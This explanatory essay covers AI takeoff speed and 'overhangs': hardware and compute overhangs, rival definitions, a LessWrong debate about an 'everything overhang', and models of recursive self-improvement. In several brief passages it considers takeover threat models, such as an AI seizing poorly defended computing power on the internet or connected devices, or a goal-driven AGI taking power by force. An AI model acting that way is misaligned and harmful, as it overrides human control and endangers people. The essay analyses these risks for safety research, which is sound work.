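# Takeoff speed and the "everything overhang": would AGI exploit the world's existing inefficiencies?

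## What do "takeoff speed" and "overhang" mean?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. An overhang is a stock of unused potential that somebody could put to use quickly once one missing piece arrives. It is one of the standard reasons for expecting a fast takeoff. In the oldest example, the world already has plenty of fast computer chips when somebody works out how to program a human-level AI, so a great many such AIs could be at work soon afterwards. The "everything overhang" applies the same reasoning to inefficiencies of every kind.

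Two levels of ability mark out the period. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system, or a group of them, that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which accompanies an economic model of the transition, counts as cognitive any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that happens in the brain, so the term covers more than office work here. A plumber's cognitive work includes seeing and hearing the leak, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next.

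### How fast, and how sudden

Writers define takeoff speeds differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, quotes his categories. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, has only two categories: soft (years or decades) and hard (minutes, days or months). A three-month takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition and hard by LessWrong's.

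Speed also differs from suddenness. A takeoff is continuous if it passes through every intermediate level of ability, and sudden if it skips some. Continuous progress can still be very fast. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down. He was describing Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

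The main argument for a continuous takeoff comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He reasons that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as a real one. If so, the world will already have changed a great deal by the time AGI arrives. He thinks history mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The best counterargument he knows is that chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but have nothing like human technology, so perhaps an AI just short of the human level would be nearly useless too. Christiano finds the analogy weak because evolution never selected chimps for the ability to do science, whereas developers will try hard to make their weaker systems useful.

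He also proposed a measurable test for slow takeoff. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some full four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before any two-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by recent standards, since doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently.

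*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, uses a calculation to show how abrupt a "slow" takeoff could feel. The calculation assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. With human output held at 1, the results are as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
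|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling comes in year 5. Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 over the four years before it, and growth in human output of even 1% a year would raise that above 2. So this economy barely passes the test for slow takeoff, even though AI's share of output rises from a tenth in year 2 to three quarters in year 5.

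Davidson turns the test into a ratio between successive doubling times. If world output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. His best guess was that the transition would include a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and he gave a better than 20% chance that one of them would exceed 8. His historical table has ratios between 2 and 3 for the doublings from 1100 to 1913, and below 2 for every doubling since. AI Impacts went further back and found only two apparent cases of output doubling in n years with no earlier doubling in 4n years. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records for that period are very sparse. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have almost no precedent.

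### Ability and effect

Christiano's test measures output, which may not keep pace with what AI can do. Davidson therefore separates capability takeoff, which is how fast AI ability rises, from impact takeoff, which is how fast AI changes the economy and the world.

For capability, he mostly counts the years between when AI could "readily" take over a fifth of all cognitive tasks and when it could take over all of them. He weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably make the necessary adjustments, and could finish them within a year if it made them a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task, so a brilliant system would automate very little if running one copy took every available chip. For impact, one of his measures is the time it takes annual growth in world output to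 rise from 5% to 20%.

Either capability takeoff or impact takeoff can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns could keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades, so a fast capability takeoff would lead to a slow impact takeoff. Or rules could keep AI from having almost any economic effect until an AGI with its own goals takes power by force, in which case the impact would arrive faster than the capability grew. Limited physical equipment can also hold back output. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour with the existing stock of machines and technology raises output only about fourfold, because tasks such as building a house also require physical work.

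An overhang can affect either kind of takeoff. Spare chips let AI do more thinking. If an AI reorganised a badly run industry, output would rise first, and AI capability would rise only if the extra output went into making better AI.

### The hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the classic definition of an overhang as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anybody develops the software. There are then probably many such systems as soon as there is one. If the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

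The idea was ten years old by then. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson was sceptical and cited the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system with the express aim of using better tools to make better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community before they become effective.

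Yudkowsky thought an AI might have ways around this. In a comment during the debate, he suggested that an AI might take over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs. LessWrong's page on takeoff cites his post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) for the claim that large "resource overhangs" make a hard takeoff more likely. The term "resource" can cover more than chips.

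Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford made the argument more precise in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They started from a common forecast of the time, that computers would soon match the brain's processing power, human-level AI would follow within a few decades, and a rapid rise to superhuman intelligence (the "singularity") would come after that. The second step is the weak one, because people can have fast hardware without knowing how to write the software. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done one after another. He suggested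 that ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand people working for ten years.

What happens next depends on whether hardware or software is scarce. If hardware is scarce, the first human-level AI runs on the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little for further copies, and an intelligence explosion can go no faster than the supply of hardware grows. If software is scarce, hardware keeps improving for years after it is powerful enough for human-level AI. Once the missing insight is found, its owners can immediately run many copies, or fast ones, or big ones. Shulman and Sandberg drew the odd conclusion that an optimist about software should expect an early and fairly gradual singularity, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. They also concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

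Others made the same argument with slightly different emphasis. Salamon (2011), also at the Singularity Institute, stressed speed, because if software was the last requirement to be met, an AI might run far faster than a human from the start. She and Luke Muehlhauser repeated the argument in a 2012 chapter. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) described AIs copying themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumber people, possibly thinking thousands or millions of times faster. The same year, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced "hardware overhang" to a wider public as one reason to expect a fast takeoff.

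In the comments under *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics* (2014), from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant took another to be saying that no overhang should exist, because somebody would already have applied the spare resources while the AI was still below the human level. This is close to Christiano's argument about worse versions. The same participant suggested in reply that the ability to use a resource might jump. A thousand more copies of a program add little until the program can do the job, and then they add a great deal. So the size of the overhang at the moment of AGI depends on how much the same resources would have helped the systems that came just before.

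### One training run, many copies

The 2010 argument depends on software arriving late. The same result can also come about without that delay, because of how developers now make AI systems. They first train a system, which takes a huge amount of computation, and then run it, which takes far less per copy.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. Suppose a developer trains the first AGI with 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days. A hundred days have 8.64 million seconds, so the chips perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Suppose also that one running copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which Davidson gives as a standard median estimate for the human brain. Then

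copies = training computation ÷ (training time × computation per copy per second) = 10²⁷ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵) ≈ 116,000.

On the day training ends, the chips that trained one AGI can run about 116,000 copies of it. The copies need no sleep, so together they can work as many hours as nearly half a million people on a 40-hour week. At the rental prices Davidson used in 2023, roughly $10 an hour for as much computation as a human brain does, running all the copies would cost about $1.2 million an hour.

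The 10¹⁵ figure is the least certain input. Nobody knows how much computation an AGI would need, and an estimate for the brain is weak evidence about a system with a different design. The chips could run about 1,160 copies if each needs a hundred times more computation than assumed, or 11.6 million if each needs a hundred times less. The calculation also assumes that the chips are as efficient at running copies as they were in training, and that the developer doesn't want them immediately for the next training run.

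Even with those allowances, the example changes the conclusion for a world where hardware is scarce. Sandberg expected little spare capacity if the first AGI runs at the limit of what its makers can afford. But if training costs far more than running the AGI, its makers can spend to their limit on training and still have enough hardware to run many copies. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* relies partly on similar numbers to argue that AIs that outnumbered people could be dangerous even if they were no smarter.

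### Rival definitions

By 2023 people were using "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" to mean so many things that Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI governance researcher, advised them to avoid the terms or define them every time. In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), he reported asking friends what the term meant and getting different answers. The most common was that there is already enough hardware for human-level AI. He thought this concept was useless because a developer with arbitrarily good methods could train such an AI on very little hardware, so the claim is meaningless unless someone specifies the methods. He also thought the world's total supply of chips was irrelevant, and that what matters is how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could use if it wanted. If the term had to have one official meaning, he preferred the extent to which developers could quickly scale up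 the largest training runs.

Replies to his post added further meanings. One commenter attributed part of the confusion to the word "takeoff", since Bostrom measured it from the arrival of AGI and Christiano from an earlier point. The commenter therefore distinguished two kinds of overhang. A pre-AGI overhang exists if somebody might find an algorithm good enough for AGI before training runs have reached the largest attainable size. A post-AGI overhang is the gap between the intelligence of the first AGI and what a better design could achieve with the same computing power. Another commenter listed seven uses of "overhang", including the likelihood that researchers have missed easy improvements and the difference between the computation needed to build a system and the computation needed to run it.

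LessWrong's reference page *Computing Overhang* defines the term as a situation where new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently. Its example is a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

In 2025 and 2026, people also used "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI models can do and what people use them for. The models already exist, but habits, permissions, and the work of fitting a new tool into old routines limit their use. If people closed this gap quickly, AI would affect the economy faster even if no model became more capable.

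| Use of the term | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang (AI Impacts) | Chips that could run many powerful AIs | The software |
| Training-versus-running overhang | The chips that trained the first AGI | The end of the training run |
| Computing overhang (LessWrong's page) | Computing power that poor algorithms waste | Better algorithms |
| Compute overhang (Stein-Perlman) | Computing power beyond the largest training run so far | A decision to scale up |
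| Post-AGI overhang | Room for a better design on the same computing power | Research, with AI's help |
| Capability overhang | Abilities that models already have | Adoption by people |

The same world can have a large overhang under one of these definitions and none under another. If a laboratory has just trained the first AGI in the largest run anyone could afford, the compute overhang is zero by Stein-Perlman's preferred definition but at its maximum by the training-versus-running calculation. The post-AGI overhang may be small or enormous, depending on how wasteful the first design was. Saying that a policy such as a pause in development "increases the overhang" therefore conveys very little unless it is clear which definition in the table is meant.

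Still, these uses all describe a fixed stock of something valuable, left by earlier events, that yields less than it could because one input is missing. When that input arrives, the yield rises faster than it would if the stock still had to be built. An overhang differs from a feedback loop, in which better AI supplies more of the inputs that improve AI further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses such a loop, in which AI systems do AI research and the gains might outpace diminishing returns. An overhang is used up after one burst of progress, though that burst may start a loop, which can keep going.

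How much an overhang speeds up takeoff depends on the size of the gap between what a resource yields now and what it could yield, and on how quickly that gap closes once the missing piece is there. For chips, the gap is large and can close quickly, because copying a finished program onto machines that are already built and plugged in takes very little time, whatever they were running before.

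## Where does the "everything overhang" argument come from, and what does it claim?

The phrase "everything overhang" comes from a dispute about computer chips in the comments on a February 2024 LessWrong post. Logan Zoellner, one of the commenters, gave his own argument that name while partly withdrawing the argument.

### Altman's chip plan

The dispute started with *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post on OpenAI's blog by Sam Altman, the company's head. He argued that a slower takeoff is safer because it gives people more time to solve safety problems and adapt. He also thought that building AGI soon would help make takeoff slow, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, so a later AGI would have more hardware to expand onto.

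A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that this contradicted the blog post in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), on his site Obsolete. A shortage of chips might limit how fast the first AGI could improve, as in Shulman and Sandberg's case of scarce hardware. Altman's plan would ease that shortage and so enlarge the overhang he had given as a reason to hurry. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's spending on chip-making equipment.

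Lovely later added that the post had aged well, since OpenAI secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. OpenAI has also started designing chips. In June 2026 it unveiled one for running AI models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026).

### From chips to everything

Lovely's post also appeared on LessWrong, where Zoellner objected that Lovely had misunderstood takeoff speed. He wrote that a slow takeoff comes earlier than a fast one because progress picks up gradually over a longer period. This is close to Christiano's view that a slower takeoff means faster progress beforehand, which he and Yudkowsky had debated in 2021. If Zoellner was right, speeding up AI now, with chips or anything else, should make takeoff slower.

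Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher and a physicist by training, replied that this follows only if nothing can change the date when takeoff ends. Suppose takeoff would start in 2030 and end in 2040. If the end date stayed the same, starting in 2025 would stretch takeoff to 15 years. But extra chips might leave the start in 2030 and bring the end forward to 2033, in which case takeoff would end sooner and be faster.

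Zoellner said he had not assumed a fixed end date. He thought that AI progress depends on cheaper chips, more spending and better algorithms, and that chips will get cheaper whatever anyone does. If a government temporarily banned large training runs, he thought developers would catch up very quickly once the ban ended, and that this catch-up would be the most dangerous period. Byrnes answered that they were discussing a plan to build chip factories, and that nobody had proposed a ban.

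Zoellner then imagined the first AGI entering a world where everybody already has a team of AI agents that look after their money, protect them from cyberattacks and do research in physics, biology and nanotechnology. In most stories about a sudden takeoff, the AGI gains power through some technology that nobody else has, such as nanomachines or computers made of DNA. If weaker AIs have already explored those technologies, the AGI will find fewer shortcuts, or less "free energy", as he put it.

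He added the general claim in an edit to the same comment. He wrote that an "advanced fab" overhang (a fab is a chip factory) or a "nanotechnology" overhang is as dangerous as a compute overhang, "so pushing all of the tech-tree ahead enhances our safety". The tech tree is the whole set of technologies, each of which makes others possible.

His example of fabs creates a difficulty for him. A fab overhang exists when people could build many more chip factories than they have. They can use it up only by building the factories, which then produce chips. Unless developers use those chips straight away, removing the fab overhang creates a compute overhang.

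### Byrnes's two thought experiments

In the comment thread on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Byrnes tested the general claim with two imaginary cases. In one, all the technical, economic and intellectual progress of the next century happens tonight. Extremely powerful AGI would exist tomorrow, after a one-day takeoff, so bringing AGI forward doesn't always make takeoff slower.

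In the other case, all humans hibernate for 20 years and then carry on where they left off. AGI comes 20 years later, but takeoff is exactly as fast. (Byrnes noted that if takeoff had already begun, the hibernation would technically make it slower.) So delaying AGI doesn't always make takeoff faster.

Zoellner could fairly object that a century of progress overnight includes the takeoff itself, when he only wanted more progress before it. But the result also holds in less extreme cases. If everything ran ten times as fast from now on, a three-year takeoff would last less than four months. The hibernation case also shows when a delay is risky. No overhang builds up while everybody is asleep, because nobody is making chips, but chip makers would keep working during a ban on large training runs. An overhang grows when one input stands still while the others advance, and it matters a great deal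 which input stands still.

Byrnes therefore asked Zoellner to name the bottleneck that separates the world from dangerous AGI. Once people know what it is, they can speed up everything else and leave the bottleneck alone for as long as possible. Most people who expect AGI to come from methods like today's, he wrote, think that the shortage of chips is all or much of the bottleneck. If they want a slow takeoff, they should put off building more chips until last. He also pointed out that Hadshar and Lintz, in a post Zoellner had linked, expected short timelines to bring a slower takeoff, partly because the compute overhang may be smaller now than later.

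A commenter who worked on AI chips offered a different defence of Altman's plan. He argued that putting chips straight into AI clusters is safer than leaving them idle around the world, because developers see what each larger system does before they build the next. He contrasted the plan with a world where investors ignore AI for 20 years while computing power becomes 256 times cheaper. Computing power that would have cost $7 trillion would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody would eventually train a very powerful AI almost casually. He also thought the chips in Altman's plan would be too specialised to run a very different kind of AI.

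Stein-Perlman has a point under his preferred definition of a compute overhang, since chips that developers immediately use for larger training runs don't add to it. But he had compared the plan with a world that has no AI industry. Byrnes said the right comparison was with a world where OpenAI is just as successful but Altman has no chip plan. He also didn't think the specialised chips would stay separate from the rest. If somebody builds a hundred factories for blue cars, red cars will get cheaper too, because the old factories will switch to making more of them. When Byrnes asked whether the plan would make takeoff faster than it would otherwise be, he was told that it would, though takeoff would not necessarily be fast, which concedes most of what Lovely had argued.

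### One example and an Amish world

Another commenter found a compute overhang plausible but thought Zoellner went too far in extending the idea to a "second-order" overhang, such as one in chip-making capacity. The commenter argued that anyone making a case for producing more computing power to prevent a later overhang should do so directly rather than generalise from "one (debatable!) example".

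A commenter on the AI Impacts blog suggests why computing power might be a special case. Many technologies probably don't develop a hardware overhang, the commenter argues, because research into the technology itself limits their progress. AI may be different because its bottleneck might be computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anybody pauses work on AI. Nanotechnology seems closer to the usual pattern. There is no large stock of nanomachines that only needs the right software, so an AGI would have to do the research and then build the equipment.

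Zoellner also imagined a world where the law freezes all technology at the level of the Amish, a religious community that avoids much modern machinery. After several thousand years, a small group secretly builds an AGI. He thought such a world would be "much more doomed than our own" because the AGI would be so far ahead of everything else.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the Amish world would have one very clever computer with nothing to take over, whereas an AGI in a modern world might seize billions of connected devices and robots. Gerald Monroe, who took Zoellner's side, argued that the extra machines would also strengthen people's defences. If AI systems below human level could do 90% of the work of making robots, he said, people could have roughly ten times as many robots and ten times the resources to deal with any threat, including a hostile AI. He accepted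 that this helps only if people can secure the robots against hacking.

Both sides are partly right about the Amish world, because an AGI could be dangerous there without taking off quickly. The gap between what people there produce and what they could produce is enormous, and they could hardly defend themselves against an AGI. But the AGI would have to build mines, power stations and factories almost from nothing, so its takeoff might be slow even if nobody could stop it. The modern world has a smaller gap and far more equipment that an AGI could use on its first day. Zoellner's example supports the view that backward societies are vulnerable, but it is poor evidence that more inefficiency makes takeoff faster.

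### The retreat and the list

When asked about the bottleneck, Zoellner said he didn't know and added, "Maybe I got carried away with the whole 'everything overhang' idea." He still thought takeoff speed was important, but far from the only thing that decides how safe the arrival of AGI will be.

He then wrote that anyone looking for obvious inefficiencies that an AGI might exploit would probably point to nuclear power, genetic engineering and zoning (the rules about what people may build where) before complaining that the world isn't building chip fabs as fast as physically possible. He kept the narrower view that creating new inefficiencies, such as a long-lasting cap on the size of training runs, is a bad idea. He said he was closest to those who want to favour technologies that make the world safer.

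This ranking weakens his original defence of Altman. If slow fab construction is a minor inefficiency, then building fabs adds chips but removes little of what an AGI could exploit. Zoellner seems to have seen the problem. He said that if America spent $7 trillion on AI, he would rather half of it went to research on controllable AI than all of it to fabs.

### Three claims

The argument runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

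- The first AGI will find large inefficiencies to exploit.
- The more slack there is in the world, the faster takeoff will be. (Slack is the gap between what a resource yields now and what it could yield if people used it better.)
- If people use up the slack before AGI arrives, takeoff will be slower.

An AGI can exploit an inefficiency only if it can supply whatever is missing. This is less certain than it looks for the items on Zoellner's list because they are obvious. Engineers already know how to build reactors, and planners know that a city could allow taller buildings. If the missing input is a permit or a majority of voters, more intelligence doesn't help much unless the AGI can persuade officials and voters or bypass them. Inefficiencies that nobody has noticed, such as a flaw in widely used software or the use of a much worse algorithm than is possible, fit the argument better,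 but nobody can say in advance how large they are.

How slack affects takeoff speed depends on timing. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024), a post about pauses in AI development, observes that an overhang does the most harm if AI uses it up in much less time than a slow takeoff would have lasted. For a slow takeoff of a couple of years, that means months. For AI to improve faster, the gains from using up the slack also have to reach whatever is limiting AI. Until then, slack may hold AI back, since a rule that keeps a country short of electricity also limits the electricity available to its data centres.

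The hardest of the three claims to defend is that using up slack before AGI arrives would slow takeoff. This claim can be false even if slack does speed takeoff up. For example, suppose that going from AGI to superintelligence takes 20 unit-years of computation, where one unit-year is one unit of computing power running for a year. A wasteful world has 2 units when AGI arrives but could have 10. The AGI reduces the waste, adding 2 units each year. After *t* years it has done 2*t* + *t*² unit-years of work, which reaches 20 after about 3.6 years.

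| World | Units when AGI arrives | Most units it could have | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, with no slack | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Wasteful | 2 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Waste removed before AGI | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Takeoff is faster in the wasteful world than in a poor world with no room for improvement. But it is faster still if people remove the waste first, because the AGI then has all 10 units from the beginning and doesn't have to remove the waste itself. The calculation considers only computing power and assumes that it is the bottleneck.

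The claim is more plausible for slack that an AGI could turn into power over people but not into faster AI research, such as badly defended computer networks. Securing those networks in advance would remove a source of power for the AGI without speeding up its development. Zoellner could also reply that the extra computing power would run weaker AIs for years before AGI arrived, so the world would have more practice and better defences by then, but this depends on the weaker AIs being useful.

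Byrnes has since written, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, that large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) will not lead to superintelligence and that some new kind of AI will. He didn't give his reasons there. He expects that getting from the first version of this new AI that can do anything important to full superintelligence will take perhaps dozens or hundreds of person-years of research. For comparison, he calculated that the AI researchers in the forecast scenario *AI 2027* do 1.6 million person-years of work in a single month. If he is right, nobody will have time to use early versions of the new AI to clear up the world's inefficiencies. People would have to do it beforehand, using the language models they already have.

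## When does an existing inefficiency make takeoff faster?

An existing inefficiency makes takeoff faster only if it passes four tests:

- The gain from removing it is large.
- AI can get the gain where people could not.
- The lead time (from deciding to exploit the inefficiency to having the gain) is shorter than the takeoff.
- The gain feeds back into AI progress.

Feedback matters only for capability takeoff. The other three tests apply to impact takeoff as well.

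How large an efficiency gain must be to matter depends on how far AI still has to go. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson measured this distance in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. His best guess was that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do a fifth of them, or about 13 doublings. If half the chips in a training cluster are idle, using them provides one of those doublings.

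Well-known inefficiencies such as those on Zoellner's list may fail the second test, because the missing input is often a permit or a vote. AI is more likely to fix an inefficiency when the missing input is skilled work. If a company wastes half its computing power because it can't hire enough engineers to rewrite its software, AI can supply the engineering.

Davidson expected takeoff to last less than four years, so a reform that took five years would come too late.

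### One-off gains and faster growth

Removing an inefficiency raises output once, without permanently raising its growth rate. At 3% a year, world output doubles in about 23 years, so a reform that doubled output would be equal to 23 years of ordinary growth. If the gain arrived evenly over ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points a year, for total growth of a little over 10%. In the eleventh year growth would drop back to 3%, though output would remain twice as high as it would otherwise have been.

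Growth of 10% a year doubles output in about seven years, which is too slow to count even as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. If output doubled in one year instead, no four-year doubling would have come before it, so it would count as a fast takeoff even if no AI system had improved.

Gains of this size are plausible. Michael Clemens's *Economics and Emigration* (2011) collects estimates of the gains from removing barriers to migration. Four studies estimate that removing all of them would raise world output by between 67% and 147%, equivalent to 17 to 31 years of growth at 3%. The estimates for removing all barriers to trade in goods, or to capital flows, are a few percent at most. The gains from migration are so much larger because the same person can produce several times as much in a rich country as in a poor one. Clemens reported that if even 5% of people in poor regions moved, the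 world would gain more than it would from completely free trade and capital flows.

The largest of these estimates assume that people keep moving until most of the gap in pay has closed, which would require unprecedented migration. Even if the true figure is only a third as large, closed borders are one of the biggest inefficiencies economists have measured.

Open borders would still do little to speed up takeoff. Economists have known about the gain for decades, and the obstacle is that voters in rich countries have not agreed to it. If they did, hundreds of millions of people would have to find homes and jobs, which would take many years. Most of the extra output would then go to food, housing and other consumption, and only a small part to AI. This inefficiency therefore easily passes the size test but does badly on the other three.

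### A model of slack

A small model shows how a one-off gain can affect AI progress when it does pass the tests. Let A be the level of AI, measured by how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R be the total research input. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as much research makes progress only twice as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises.

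Now suppose that AI does all the research. Then R = mA, where m is the slack that somebody has opened up. In the world as it stands, m = 1. If an AGI found a way to give AI researchers four times as much computing power, m would be 4. Replacing R with mA gives

growth rate of A = k × m^λ × A^(λ−β).

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the same equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), with total computing power devoted to AI research in place of m.

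If λ is greater than β, each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner and growth accelerates. On paper, A becomes infinite after a time of

1 ÷ [(λ − β) × k × m^λ × A₀^(λ−β)],

where A₀ is the starting level. Slack therefore shortens the time left by a factor of m^λ. With m = 4 and λ = 0.5, that factor is 2, so the time left halves. If λ is less than β, ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves, and growth slows down.

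The table shows both cases with λ = 0.5. AI starts at level 1 and, without slack, initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

| Rise in AI level | Years if β = 0.3 | With m = 4 | Years if β = 0.7 | With m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 times | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 times | 3.7 | 1.9 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| Infinite | 5.0 | 2.5 | Never | Never |

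Each tenfold improvement takes less time than the one before when β is 0.3, and more time when β is 0.7. Slack halves all the times in the table, but it can't make growth accelerate when β is 0.7, because acceleration depends on λ and β, not on m.

In the slowing case, slack raises AI's level of ability. After ten years with β at 0.7, AI is about 13 times better with the slack than without it, but it is growing at 40% a year instead of 33%, and the two rates keep getting closer. If superintelligence is a fixed level of ability, AI reaches it in half the time with the slack. An inefficiency can therefore shorten takeoff considerably without causing anything like an explosion.

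### Where the model may fail

The table assumes that all the slack is available on the first day. If the gain arrives after a lead time of L years, and takeoff would have lasted T years without it, takeoff instead lasts L + (T − L) ÷ m^λ years, provided L is less than T. The results below again use m = 4 and λ = 0.5.

| Takeoff without slack | Lead time of 6 months | Lead time of 2 years | Lead time of 5 years |
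|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3 years | 1.75 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| 10 years | 5.25 years | 6 years | 7.5 years |

Existing inefficiencies shorten takeoff the most when it would otherwise have been slow. This is a problem for anyone who fears the everything overhang because they expect a sudden takeoff. If AI is going to reach superintelligence within a year anyway, it will do so before most of the world's inefficiencies have been exploited.

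The model also assumes that slack multiplies the whole research input, but usually it would multiply only one part, such as electricity or chips. When a developer spends its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in one input raises total research input by that input's share of the budget. So if an input accounts for a third of the budget and its supply quadruples, research input rises by a factor of about 1.6, provided its share stays the same. With λ at 0.5, the time left falls by about a fifth instead of a half. It falls by less if the other inputs become bottlenecks.

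The model also favours sceptics too much by treating m as fixed, when a better AI might find more slack. Suppose m grows with the level of AI, as A^μ. The growth rate of A then depends on A^(λ(1+μ)−β), so growth accelerates if λ(1 + μ) is greater than β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, progress slows down if m is fixed. If μ is 0.5, it speeds up, because 0.75 is greater than 0.7. This may be the best case for the everything overhang, since a steady supply of new inefficiencies could start an acceleration that AI research alone could not. The acceleration would last only as long as the supply. If m could grow only fourfold, the AI would have used up the whole gain by the time it was 16 times better than at the start, and progress would begin to slow again.

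Nobody should take the infinite value of A literally, and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. He shows that A can become infinite in a finite time only if the feedback loop, in which AI designs, builds and uses its successor, can take less and less time, falling towards zero. This holds however large each improvement is. Slack that makes each improvement larger therefore won't change this, but slack that shortens the loop might, until some slow step sets a limit.

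He also points out that a model like this one describes efficiency (how many AI researchers of a given quality can run on the available chips) rather than intelligence. AIs could also work on making themselves smarter, so he regards the result as something like a lower bound.

### What published models include

Researchers often estimate λ and β together as the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research. It is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, growth accelerates when the ratio is above 1.

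Davidson's estimate for software was 1.25, based partly on what he called a shaky estimate of how fast research spending had grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. These estimates are at or just above the dividing line, and neither is precise enough to show which side the true value is on.

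AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research productivity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

By their figures, a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so gaining one point takes an improvement of about 15%. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

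Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. In a survey for Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the engineers very probably overestimated, so the true figure may be lower, but they also think it is rising. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

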